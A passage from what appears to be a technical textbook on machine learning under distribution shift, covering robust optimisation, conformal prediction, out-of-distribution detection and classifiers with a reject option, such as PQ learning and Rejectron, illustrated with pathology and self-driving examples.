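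The safety-reserve formulas select B even when θ can take any value. The best possible error is 3% if all slides are pale and 10% if all are dark. Classifier A's error can exceed the best possible by 15 points, C's by 7, and B's by at most 3. Measured as a multiple of the best possible error, the worst cases are 2.5 for A, 3.3 for C and 2 for B. DRO selects C because its error on dark slides is two points lower than B's, and doesn't take into account that its error on pale slides is four points higher. The safety-reserve formulas seem preferable when some conditions are hard for every classifier. DRO is the more direct method if the harm itself must stay below a fixed limit.

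### The guarantee covers only the chosen set

None of these figures measures how the classifiers would perform at a hospital whose scanner blurs the image. No mixture of sharp pale and sharp dark slides includes blurred ones, so all three classifiers could fail there.

Group DRO has the same limit. Its set U contains every mixture of the training domains, and the worst mixture is always a single domain, so the method concentrates on the domain with the highest loss. In another WILDS task, classifiers had to detect abuse in online comments, some of which mentioned particular religious or ethnic groups. All the groups appeared in training, and group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 56% to 70%. On Camelyon17, the fifth hospital was not a mixture of the three training hospitals, and the method did not help.

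Group DRO can also do worse than ordinary training. The gap was largest on DomainNet, one of the DomainBed data sets, where group DRO reached 33.7% accuracy on unseen domains and ordinary training reached 41.2%. This may be because group DRO kept giving extra weight to a domain that was hard for every classifier, as in the choice of C.

Developers can instead define U by its size, without naming any groups. For example, U could include every distribution in which no labelled example is more than k times as common as in training. In the worst of these distributions, every misclassified example is k times as common, so a classifier with an ordinary error of e has a worst-case error of ke, up to 100%. With an ordinary error of 5%, the worst case is 25% for k = 5 and 100% for k = 20. If all errors count equally, minimising this worst case selects the same classifier as ordinary training, because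 the worst case rises with the ordinary error. Developers get a more cautious error estimate but not a safer classifier. To get a different classifier, they have to specify which kinds of change they expect.

No amount of training data from other hospitals can confirm that a new hospital belongs to U. Developers have to justify their choice of U from what they know about laboratories and scanners, or restrict where people may use the system.

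### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction leaves the classifier unchanged but gives a set of labels instead of a single label, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the correct one. The mathematician Vladimir Vovk and his colleagues developed the idea, and the common version takes only a few steps.

Suppose a developer wants the correct label to be in the set 90% of the time and has 99 labelled patches that were not used in training. The developer scores each patch as 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct label, so a higher score means a worse prediction. The developer sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.7. For a new patch, the set includes every label with a score of 0.7 or less, meaning a probability of at least 0.3. If the classifier gives "tumour" a probability of 95%, the set contains only "tumour". If it gives "tumour" 60%, the other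 label has 40%, so the set contains both and a pathologist has to decide.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the 99 old patches and the new one are equally likely to have come in any order. The new patch's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, if there are no ties. It has a 90% chance of ranking 90th or lower, and in that case the set contains the correct label. In general, with n calibration examples and a permitted failure rate α, the developer takes the score of rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and

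Pr[ correct label is in the set ] ≥ 1 − α

This holds for any classifier, however bad, because a bad one produces more sets with both labels. But it is an average over all patches, so if 10% of patches contain tumour, a method that always answers "normal" also achieves 90%. Calibrating separately on tumour and normal patches avoids this problem.

Slides from a new hospital are not exchangeable with the training slides. The network in WILDS always gave a single label, so its prediction sets contained the correct answer only when that label was right. This happened about 93% of the time at familiar hospitals and 70% at the fifth, which was not in the training data.

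A developer might treat whole hospitals as the exchangeable units. If the developer measures the error rate at n hospitals that supplied no training data, there is at most a 1/(n + 1) chance that the next hospital has a higher error rate than all of them. With four hospitals that limit is one in five, and reducing it to 5% takes 19 hospitals. The argument also requires the next hospital to be typical, so it would not have applied to the fifth hospital in WILDS, which Koh and colleagues chose because it was unusual.

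### Conformal prediction when the data shift

If developers have unlabelled deployment inputs and covariate shift holds, they can apply importance weights to the calibration scores. Without those inputs, they can assume a limit on the shift. Let d be the total variation distance between the calibration and deployment distributions, counting both inputs and labels. No event's probability can differ by more than d between the two, so

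Pr[ correct label is in the set ] ≥ 1 − α − d

If d is at most 5%, calibrating for 95% guarantees 90%. Once d reaches 10%, the only way to guarantee 90% with this method is to include every label in every prediction. On Camelyon17, the probability of a correct answer fell by 22.9 points between the training hospitals and the fifth, so d was at least about 23%. A developer who had assumed d was at most 5% would have had a false guarantee and would have needed labels from the fifth hospital to discover the error.

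When correct labels arrive after each prediction, the method can adjust itself. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a simple rule in 2021. Let err_t be 1 if the set at step t missed the correct label and 0 if it did not. The failure rate used for the next prediction is

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

where γ is a small step size. After a miss, α_t falls and the sets get larger. After a success, it rises slightly and they shrink. When α_t drops below 0, the set includes every label and cannot miss, and when it exceeds 1, the set is empty and must miss. So α_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T steps shows that the average miss rate differs from α by at most

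( max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ ) / (γT)

With α and α₁ both 10% and γ = 0.01, this is 9.1 points after 1,000 predictions and 0.9 after 10,000. The result holds wherever the data come from, including a new hospital, a new scanner or even an adversary who chooses the inputs.

The guarantee is weaker for any particular prediction. Misses can cluster just after a change, before the sets have grown. A method that gave both labels nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time would satisfy the same guarantee without looking at the slides. The rule suits a laboratory where pathologists check every slide within a few days, although late labels delay the correction. It is less suitable for a self-driving car, which must be right before it has made thousands of predictions in the new conditions, and where a collision may be the only evidence that the system missed a pedestrian.

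## Detecting unfamiliar inputs: a classifier shown a kind of image it never learned

A classifier built to choose between "tumour" and "normal" will give one of those labels to a photograph of a shoe. Engineers would like to add a detector for such inputs, so that the system can abstain and hand them to a fallback. The impossibility theorem of Ben-David and colleagues assumes that the learner labels every input, so it might not apply to a system that can abstain.

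An out-of-distribution input comes from a distribution other than the training distribution. It may be an altered version of a familiar category, such as a cartoon of a cat, or belong to a category the classifier has no label for, such as an aeroplane shown to a classifier for cats and dogs. The classifier might label the cartoon correctly, but any label it gives the aeroplane will be wrong. Most research on detectors concerns new categories.

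### Confidence and distance

For each category k, the last layer of a neural network computes a number called a logit, ℓ_k. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k(x) = exp(ℓ_k) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

The simplest detector rejects an input if the maximum softmax probability, the highest probability the network assigns to any class, is below a threshold. This works if the network is less confident about inputs unlike its training data.

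Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. With two categories, logits of 9 and 5 give the first category a probability of 98.2%, and so do logits of 1 and −3, although the second input matches both categories poorly. A related score, the maximum logit, distinguishes the two inputs because it is 9 for the first and 1 for the second.

High confidence usually means that an input is far from the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one label to another. That distance is informative near the training data but means little elsewhere. Suppose a classifier uses length to tell cars from trucks, and the training set contains cars about 4 metres long and trucks about 10 metres long. It might learn the rule

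Pr[truck] = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × (length − 7)))

This gives a 10-metre truck a 99.75% probability of being a truck. A 100-metre train gets a probability even closer to 1, although no training example was anywhere near that long. Du (2025), in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, attributes this kind of overconfidence to empirical risk minimisation, which places the boundary without regard to inputs outside the training distribution.

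Other detectors measure distance from the training data. They usually use the numbers in the layer just before the logits, which are the features the network has learned. Let z be the features of an input, μ_k the average features of category k, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary within a category and how they vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance to category k is

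D_k² = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

The detector rejects an input if even the nearest category is too far away. The matrix Σ⁻¹ scales the differences according to how much the features usually vary. If the features are uncorrelated, a difference of 5 in a feature with a standard deviation of 1 adds 25 to the total, but the same difference in a feature with a standard deviation of 10 adds only 0.25.

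Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, as in the pathology tests. Here, AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, with a tie counting as half. A detector in use also needs a threshold, so researchers often choose one that accepts 95% of familiar inputs and report how many unfamiliar inputs it also accepts.

### Dogs that look like cats

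Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on small photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test images correctly. They then showed it dogs and used the Mahalanobis distance to detect them as unfamiliar, which gave an AUROC of 0.537, close to chance. The features of the dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, because the network did not need any feature that separates cats from dogs to tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks.

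Confidence can also fail to distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones. A second network, trained only on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Familiar images can get low confidence, too. Many images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, show objects from several categories, so more than one label may be correct. When Li and colleagues used confidence-based scores to tell these images from images of new categories, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

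To find out how much of the error a better detector could remove, they fitted a linear classifier to the features of four networks trained on ImageNet. This classifier, which they call an oracle, learned from labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector would not have. It still could not separate the two completely on the harder data sets. They treat the remaining error, 1 minus the oracle's AUROC, as the minimum for any method based on those features. The true minimum may be slightly lower, because a nonlinear classifier could find differences that a linear one misses.

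A second test measured the harm from irrelevant features by replacing the features with 32 to 256 combinations of them, with the number chosen to work best against a particular set of unfamiliar images. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by an average of more than 10 percentage points.

A simple calculation shows how irrelevant features can make detection so much worse. Suppose unfamiliar images differ from familiar ones by three standard deviations in one feature and not at all in the others, and the features are independent and normally distributed. A detector that uses only the informative feature has an AUROC of about 0.97. If it also uses 499 irrelevant features, the squared distance of a familiar image averages 500, with a standard deviation of about 32. An unfamiliar image's average is only 9 higher, so the AUROC falls to about 0.58.

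The best features to use depend on the unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues found the best 32 combinations of features for ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from new categories, but using these made the same detector worse at recognising photographs of textures and of unfamiliar plants and animals. Developers who already had examples of the unfamiliar category could choose the right features, but they could also just add the category to the training set.

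### Absent features

Detectors that use confidence often work better than those that use distance. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that this is because confidence-based detectors respond mainly to the absence of familiar features, not to the presence of new ones. Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten categories in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and tested it on all ten. Images from the six known categories strongly activated about ten features on average, while images from the four new categories activated about six.

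They repeated the comparison on other data sets, with these AUROCs:

| Score | CIFAR-10, 6 known and 4 new | CIFAR-100, 10 known and 10 new | ImageNet, easier new categories | ImageNet, harder new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.883 | 0.757 | 0.818 | 0.732 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.878 | 0.726 | 0.785 | 0.718 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.597 | 0.540 | 0.635 | 0.515 |

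Training pulls the known categories into separate clusters away from the centre of the feature space. Most images from new categories stay near the centre, and others fall inside the known clusters. An unfamiliar image is therefore often not an outlier, which helps explain the poor results of using distance to detect one.

If detectors respond to missing features, hiding a familiar object should make it look new. Dietterich and Guyer tested this on another set of photographs. When they blurred the main object in the familiar images, AUROC fell from 0.671 to 0.540. A pedestrian half hidden by a parked van could set off a false alarm for the same reason. Dietterich and Guyer also expect a detector to miss a new object in the same image as a familiar one, because the familiar object activates the usual features. They suggest scoring each object separately, which works only if the software has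 first found the new object.

New categories that closely resemble known ones are especially hard to detect. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", because the classifier mistakes them for known categories with high confidence.

Training on more categories improves detection. In the CIFAR-100 test, Dietterich and Guyer added 80 categories to the training set but used only the logits of the original ten for detection. The AUROC of the maximum logit rose from 0.757 to 0.886. On the network trained with the added categories, the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.588.

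### Larger models, ensembles and outlier exposure

Li and colleagues found that larger models trained on more data also improve detection, but slowly. Their largest was a version of DINOv2, which learns features from internet-scale collections of unlabeled images. With the maximum softmax probability and a threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet images, it wrongly accepted 56% of ImageNet-OOD images. A much smaller network trained only on ImageNet accepted 77%. Even the oracle's error on the largest model's features was more than 5%.

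Another approach is to train an ensemble of networks and measure epistemic uncertainty by how much they disagree. Li and colleagues object that this measures uncertainty about the model's parameters, which would vanish with unlimited training data even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. They tested a simpler method that estimates uncertainty about a network's last layer, and it did get worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as the training set grew.

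This is weaker evidence against ensembles of whole networks. Networks with different parameters can give the same outputs on every familiar input and different outputs elsewhere, so adding familiar data need not remove all their disagreement. But if every network has learned features that make dogs look like cats, they will all classify a dog as a cat. Dietterich and Guyer expect only modest gains unless the networks learn substantially different features.

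Outlier exposure adds unfamiliar images to the training set and trains the network to give every category an equal probability for those images. In Li and colleagues' experiment, this improved the detection of most new categories, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the added images. It also reduced accuracy on altered versions of familiar categories, such as images with added noise or fog, by more than 10%. This loss could outweigh the benefit for a car, which needs to recognise pedestrians in fog.

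Li and colleagues also tried giving the classifier an extra category for everything else. The known categories were keyboards and porcupines, and the examples of "everything else" were cups and skyscrapers. The classifier correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Du generates artificial outliers instead of collecting real ones, which makes examples easier to get. But if Li and colleagues are right, these outliers will help mainly with unfamiliar inputs that resemble them.

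### When detection can be learned

Could a perfect model of the training distribution solve the problem? A detector could then reject any input with a low probability density, p_in(x). But suppose a share α of deployment inputs are unfamiliar and have density p_out(x). By Bayes' theorem,

Pr[unfamiliar | x] / Pr[familiar | x] = (α / (1 − α)) × p_out(x) / p_in(x)

Whether an input is unfamiliar depends on a ratio of two densities, as in importance weighting. A model of the training distribution supplies only one of them, p_in(x), and the developers have no sample from the other. Li and colleagues give an example with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the training images show dogs and half show cats, with the breeds in each half equally common, each dog breed makes up 0.05% of the data and each cat breed 5%. A detector based on how common each breed is would treat every dog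 as 100 times as unusual as every cat.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies when a learner trained only on familiar examples can approach the best possible detector, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be. It proves that this is impossible in general if the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. For example, suppose half of the familiar inputs and all of the unfamiliar ones fall in the same region. If 10% of deployment inputs are unfamiliar, accepting the region gives an error rate of 10% and rejecting it gives 45%. If 80% are unfamiliar, accepting it gives 80% and rejecting it gives 10%. The training data are the same in both cases, so the learner cannot tell whether to accept or reject the region.

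Fang and colleagues showed that even when the two distributions have disjoint supports, meaning that no input can come from both, ordinary neural networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that the result is little practical help.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that disjoint supports do not guarantee accurate detection, even when detectors can be of any complexity. Suppose familiar and unfamiliar inputs are different numbers between 0 and 1, interleaved as finely as one likes. After a million familiar examples, almost any other number could still belong to either group. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that every learner has an expected error of at least about α(1 − α) on some such problem, where α is the fraction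 of inputs that are unfamiliar. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, this bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error from accepting every input as familiar.

Their positive results use two standards. Under the stricter one, developers can calculate in advance how many examples will be enough. Under the looser one, the learner eventually stops with a detector that is probably accurate, but developers can't know in advance the maximum number of examples it will need.

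A detector can meet the looser standard if every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. It accepts any input within τ of a training example and rejects the rest, so it never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. If the developers also know the greatest possible distance between two familiar inputs, the detector meets the stricter standard too.

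The number of examples can still be enormous. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in each feature and τ is 0.1. Covering 90% of them takes at least 29 examples with two features and at least 3.5 billion with ten. The developers must also know how close an unfamiliar input could come to a familiar one. In the features of Li and colleagues' network, the dogs overlapped with the cats, so no gap separated them.

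Disjoint supports are also enough if the developers can bound how quickly one of the two densities changes. As with a gap, the stricter standard also requires a limit on the spread of familiar inputs. If the bound is on the familiar density, the detector accepts inputs in regions where that density is high enough. The developers then need to know the bound and that no unfamiliar input falls within the familiar density's support.

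If the unfamiliar density is the smooth one, few unfamiliar inputs can be very close to a familiar example, so the detector accepts small regions around the training examples. But this requires knowing something about inputs nobody has seen. A broken camera that always produces the same grey frame would violate the smoothness assumption, because all the probability would be on a single image.

Garov and Chaudhuri's last assumption is that familiar inputs form a convex set, so any input on a straight line between two familiar inputs is also familiar. Together with disjoint supports, this is enough when inputs have a single feature, but not when they have two or more, because most familiar inputs might lie on the curved edge of the set, where the training examples do not enclose them. Requiring the familiar distribution to have a density rules this out and meets the looser standard, but not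 the stricter one. To rely on convexity, developers would have to know that no unfamiliar input lies between familiar ones, but in Dietterich and Guyer's experiment most of the new images lay between the known clusters.

All these results concern detectors trained only on familiar inputs. Other guarantees become possible when the learner also has a batch of unlabelled test inputs.

### Foundation models as detectors

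Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do reasonably well on benchmarks because real data have helpful properties that the worst cases in the theorems lack. Foundation models may make such properties more common. In his lecture slides *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, Dietterich (2025) credits foundation models and other advances in deep learning with major improvements. A model trained on all available images, including copies with simulated snow and rain, should learn features for most of the visible world. For example, a car's classifier may have no label for the OneWheel, an electric board with one large wheel, but a foundation model should have the features to separate it from every known object. He adds that no method is guaranteed to detect all novelty.

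In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from mistakes in ImageNet. They examined images that earlier annotators had not matched to any of the 1,000 categories, and kept 655 that clearly showed something outside them. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish that the original annotators had labelled an electric ray.

They paired eight classifiers with 21 detectors and set each threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. The best pair used DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and still accepted 64.4% of the unfamiliar images. For a small network trained only on ImageNet, the best detector accepted 80.2% of them. Versions of the Mahalanobis distance were the best detectors for six of the eight classifiers, so its poor results in 2022 do not seem to hold for newer models and improved formulas.

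Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that match images with text. One method compares an image with the names of the known categories and with a long list of other words. Let a(x, t) be a measure of how well image x matches text t. The score is the known names' share of the total:

s(x) = Σ_known a(x, t) / ( Σ_known a(x, t) + Σ_other a(x, t) )

If an image matches "scooter" three times as well as all the known names combined, and nothing else matches, its score is 1/4. The method needs a list of possible unfamiliar objects, so it is better suited to unfamiliar objects that people can anticipate than to unexpected ones. Every combination of model and detector tested accepted at least 51% of the unfamiliar images.

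The test may exaggerate the problem. More than half of its images show a close relative of the category they were originally labelled as, such as a different breed or a nearly identical instrument. Confusing two kinds of fish is also less serious than failing to notice an obstacle. ImageNet's training set probably contains similar labelling mistakes, which could have taught classifiers to accept some of these objects. On NINCO, an earlier benchmark, the best supervised methods accepted a share of unfamiliar images 3.8 times lower than on this test.

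Even a good detector can produce too many false alarms for use in a car. Suppose one object in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the detector has the same error rates as the best pair. Out of 100,000 objects, it flags about 36 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 4,995 familiar ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. Even if it caught every unfamiliar object at this threshold, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. A less sensitive threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more unfamiliar objects.

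Good benchmark results for foundation models are also hard to interpret, because a category that is new to the classifier may not be new to the underlying model. Li and colleagues found that AUROC on ImageNet-OOD jumped for some models that had previously trained on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection the test images came from, but their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images hardly changed.

Developers of large models often disclose little about their training images, so outsiders usually cannot check for this overlap. The overlap isn't necessarily bad for safety. If a foundation model was trained on thousands of images of OneWheels, its features may help a car detect that its classifier has no label for one. But then a test on OneWheels would not show how well the detector handles a vehicle invented after the training data were collected. Testing that would require objects known to be newer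 than the training data, or a model whose training images are public.

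## Refusing to classify: guarantees when test data may come from anywhere

A learner can have a guarantee that holds for any deployment distribution if it is allowed to decline to classify some inputs and is given a batch of unlabelled deployment inputs before classifying. However, it may decline to classify most deployment inputs.

The reject option dates from early research on machines that read text. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) treated reading badly printed characters as a statistical decision and looked for the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. Chow's rule is to reject an input when the probability of its most likely label falls below a threshold. Suppose the penalty is 10 for a wrong answer, 2 for a rejection and 0 for a correct answer. The threshold is then 80%, where answering has an expected penalty of 2, the same as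 rejecting. If the most likely label has a probability of 70%, the expected penalty for answering is 3, so the machine should reject. At 90% it is 1, so the machine should answer.

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that they are usually unknown in real problems. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that errors in the estimated probabilities worsen the trade-off between misclassifying and rejecting, and got better results on remote-sensing images with a separate threshold for each category. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) calls Chow's rule inappropriate for confidence scores estimated from data. Separate thresholds may correct modest errors in the probabilities, but they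 would not have helped with the 100-metre train that a classifier labelled a truck with near certainty.

### PQ learning

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, do without estimated probabilities. They call the training distribution P and the deployment distribution Q. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It then outputs a classifier h and a set S of inputs that it is willing to classify. It PQ-learns a family of candidate classifiers if, given enough data, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

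Pr_P[x is not in S] + Pr_Q[x is in S and h(x) is wrong] ≤ ε

The guarantee must hold for every P, every Q and every labelling rule in the family. Ben-David and colleagues' impossibility theorem does not rule out such a guarantee, because the learner can abstain.

The first term is the share of training-like inputs that the system rejects. Without it, a learner could meet the guarantee by rejecting everything. Limiting rejections under Q instead would not work, because sometimes the system should reject nearly all deployment inputs.

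The other term is a share of all deployment inputs, not of the ones the system accepts. If it is 1% and the system accepts only a tenth of its inputs, up to 10% of its answers may be wrong.

### Finding an interval

Goldwasser and colleagues use a simple problem to show why a learner needs both the ability to abstain and the deployment inputs. The correct label is 1 for every number inside some interval and 0 outside it, and the learner has to find the interval.

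Suppose some training examples have label 1. Every number between the lowest and the highest of them must also have label 1. Every number beyond the nearest example with label 0 on either side must have label 0. The numbers in the two gaps between these regions could have either label, so the learner rejects them and makes no errors. A learner that had to classify every input could not guarantee this, since all the deployment inputs might fall in one of the gaps.

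Now suppose every training example has label 0. The interval must lie in a gap between neighbouring examples or beyond the outermost ones, but the learner can't tell which. Without deployment inputs, it would have to reject every input in these gaps to be safe. With 1,000 deployment inputs, it can count how many fall in each gap, reject those in any gap that contains more than 10, and answer 0 everywhere else. It then makes at most 10 errors on the batch, because the interval fits inside a single gap.

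This rejects few inputs from the training distribution. At most 90 gaps can contain more than 10 of the 1,000 deployment inputs. With 10,000 training examples there are 10,001 gaps, so 90 typical gaps hold about 0.9% of the training distribution. An adversary who targeted the gaps with the most training probability could raise that share to about 5%.

### How Rejectron works

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, applies the same idea to other families of classifiers.

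1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Search the family for a rival c that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on as many accepted deployment inputs as possible. At the start, all of them count as accepted.
3. If even the best rival disagrees with h on a share of at most ε of the deployment inputs, stop.
4. Otherwise, reject every input on which c and h differ, and go back to step 2.

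In the interval problem, if the training data contain no positive examples, h could output 0 everywhere. Among the intervals that agree with h on the training data, the one that disagrees with it on the most deployment inputs covers the gap between training examples that contains the most of those inputs. Rejectron refuses to classify inputs in that gap, then repeats the step until no remaining gap contains more than a share ε of the deployment inputs.

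To find the rival, the algorithm maximises

score(c) = (share of deployment inputs that are accepted and on which c and h differ) − (n + 1) × (share of training examples on which they differ)

A single disagreement on the training examples lowers the score by (n + 1)/n, which is more than all the deployment inputs together can add. The best rival therefore agrees with h on every training example. Developers can find it by running an ordinary training algorithm on a data set with n + 1 copies of each training example, labelled by h, and one copy of each accepted deployment input, with the label opposite to h's. The classifier with the fewest errors on this data set is the best rival. With 1,000 training examples and 1,000 deployment inputs, the data set has about a million entries.

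This limits the errors because the true labelling rule belongs to the family and agrees with h on the training examples, so it is itself a possible rival. If the accepted inputs that h gets wrong made up more than a share ε of all deployment inputs, the true rule would disagree with h on those inputs and Rejectron would not have stopped. The algorithm does not need to identify which rival is the true rule.

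Each round rejects more than a share ε of the deployment inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. No round rejects a training example. A selector that accepts all n training examples and uses only a few rivals will probably accept most new inputs from P.

### The number of examples

The guarantee depends on the family's VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs to which its candidates can give every combination of labels. For intervals, d is 2, because any interval that contains the outer two of three points also contains the middle one.

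A smaller ε allows fewer errors but more rivals, which makes the selector more complicated. Ignoring logarithms, the errors are of order ε and the rejections under P are of order d/(nε). The two are equal when ε is √(d/n). The precise theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error term is at most 2ε* and the rejection rate under P is at most ε*, where

ε* = √( 8d ln(2n) / n ) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

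For intervals, 10,000 examples of each kind guarantee with 95% confidence that the error is at most 26% and the rejection rate at most 13%. A million of each kind reduce these limits to about 3.1% and 1.5%. These are worst-case figures, but intervals are one of the simplest families.

When the training and deployment distributions are the same, learning theory gives an error of order d/n, so halving the error takes about twice as many examples, compared with four times as many to halve √(d/n). Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid the slower √(d/n) rate in general. For some families and some pairs of distributions, the expected total of errors and rejections is at least a constant times √(d/n), even with unlimited deployment inputs.

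The deployment inputs may also come from an adversary who knows h, the training examples and the algorithm. A similar bound then applies to the errors on those inputs, but the adversary has to submit them all before Rejectron decides which to reject.

### Handwritten letters

To test the approach, Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight handwritten lowercase letters. They built two test sets of 48,000 images each, half of which were lowercase letters. In one set, the other half were capitals of the same letters. For the other set, they took one misclassified image of each letter and added 3,000 near-copies of it, each with a slight change to a single pixel.

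For comparison they used SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain from training data alone.

| Inputs | Rejected by SelectiveNet | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lowercase letters | 21.1% | 0.02% |
| Lowercase letters and capitals | 45.9% | 0.8% |
| Lowercase letters and copied mistakes | 24.0% | 76.8% |

SelectiveNet rejected most of the capitals but accepted the copied mistakes. Any method that ignores the deployment inputs has this weakness, because an adversary can find a single accepted mistake and repeat it.

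Goldwasser and colleagues tested the simplest, one-round form of a related algorithm, not Rejectron itself. It trains one classifier to separate training images from deployment images and rejects the images that most clearly come from deployment. With a suitable threshold, it rejected few ordinary letters and made few errors on either test set. This version does not have the theorem's guarantee.

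The test with capitals is the more realistic one, and SelectiveNet did very well on it without using any deployment inputs. Copied mistakes can matter outside spam too, since a fleet of cars that passes the same misread sign every day would repeat an error in much the same way. Goldwasser and colleagues mention lung scans from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which might each look normal but together form a suspicious cluster.

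### How much the system may reject

PQ learning limits rejections in deployment only in relation to the distance between the distributions:

rejection rate under Q ≤ rejection rate under P + total variation distance

This holds because the probability of any event, including rejection, differs between P and Q by at most that distance. If the system rejects 1% of training-like inputs and the distance is 0.6, it may reject up to 61% of deployment inputs, which is too many for a self-driving car. When the supports do not overlap, the distance is 1 and the system may reject everything.

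A tighter bound holds for inputs that also occur in training. If some inputs are at most Λ times as common in deployment as in training, rejections of those inputs make up a fraction of all deployment inputs that is at most Λ times the rejection rate under P. In the earlier pedestrian-detector example, night images were five times as common in deployment. With a 1% rejection rate under P, the system would reject at most 5% of deployment inputs, whereas the total-variation bound allows 41%. If 5% of deployment images show fog and the rest are split evenly between day and night, the system would reject at most just under 10% of deployment inputs, even if it rejected every fog image.

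### What the guarantee still assumes

"Any pair of distributions" refers only to the inputs. The correct label for each input must stay the same, so PQ learning does not cover concept shift.

The true labelling rule must also belong to a family that the developers chose in advance. In the earlier example, 500 training numbers, all labelled 0, alternate with 500 deployment numbers whose labels might all be 1. If the family contains only thresholds, no rival rule fits the training data and disagrees on the deployment numbers, so Rejectron would accept all of them and could get every one wrong. Rejectron would reject them all if the family also contained the alternating rule, but the developers would have to think of that rule first. They could choose an extremely rich family to be safe, such as large neural networks, but the VC dimension of such a family is often greater than the number of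 training examples, and then the bound gives no information.

If no candidate is perfect, the guarantee weakens quickly. When the best candidate has an error rate of up to η on both distributions, no learner can guarantee error and rejection rates both below √(η/8). For η = 2%, this bound is 5%.

Finally, the learner needs a batch of deployment inputs before it decides what to reject, and in the worst case the batch has to be of order d/ε². This suits a website that checks a day's images overnight. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that even late rejections can be useful, for instance if a cluster of strange scans reveals a new disease. They are less useful to a self-driving car, which has to react to an object before reaching it.

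They also warn against using abstention as a substitute for better data. Commercial software that predicts gender from photographs has been much less accurate for people with dark skin, probably because of its training images. A version that can abstain might refuse to classify those people far more often than others, which could also harm them. In such cases they recommend collecting more diverse data or not using machine learning.

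### Accepting or refusing the whole test set

Rejectron relies on finding the candidate with the fewest errors, which can take impractically long to compute even for simple families. Adam Klivans, Konstantinos Stavropoulos and Arsen Vasilyan proposed a less demanding goal in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023). Their TDS learner receives the same data but accepts or refuses the test set as a whole. If it accepts, its classifier must have a low error on the test distribution. It must accept with high probability when the training and test distributions are identical.

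If a fleet encounters fog 5% of the time, a PQ learner can reject the foggy images and classify the rest, while a TDS learner may refuse the entire batch. The basic definition of TDS learning allows this refusal even when the shift is tiny and harmless.

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan found efficient algorithms for several families when the training distribution has a convenient form, such as a bell curve in every direction. They also found families that can be learned efficiently when there is no shift, but not in the TDS model. When no candidate is perfect, no TDS learner can guarantee an error much below the joint error λ, which nobody can measure without deployment labels.

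In May 2026, Klivans, Patel and colleagues proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that judging a whole batch is computationally equivalent to judging each input if the algorithms must work for every training distribution. Anyone with an efficient algorithm for one task can build an efficient algorithm for the other, even though judging a whole batch looks much easier.

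Developers can easily turn a PQ learner into a TDS learner by running it on the test set and rejecting the whole set if the learner rejects too many examples.

The other direction requires turning decisions about batches into decisions about single inputs. If the TDS learner accepts the test set, developers can use its classifier on every test input. Suppose instead it accepts 99% of batches of 1,000 training inputs but only 49% of batches of 1,000 test inputs. If developers replace the training inputs in a batch with test inputs, one at a time, the acceptance rate falls by 50 percentage points over 1,000 replacements, so at least one replacement lowers it by 0.05 percentage points or more. Developers can then put an unknown input in that position and run the learner, which gives them a very weak test of where the input came from.

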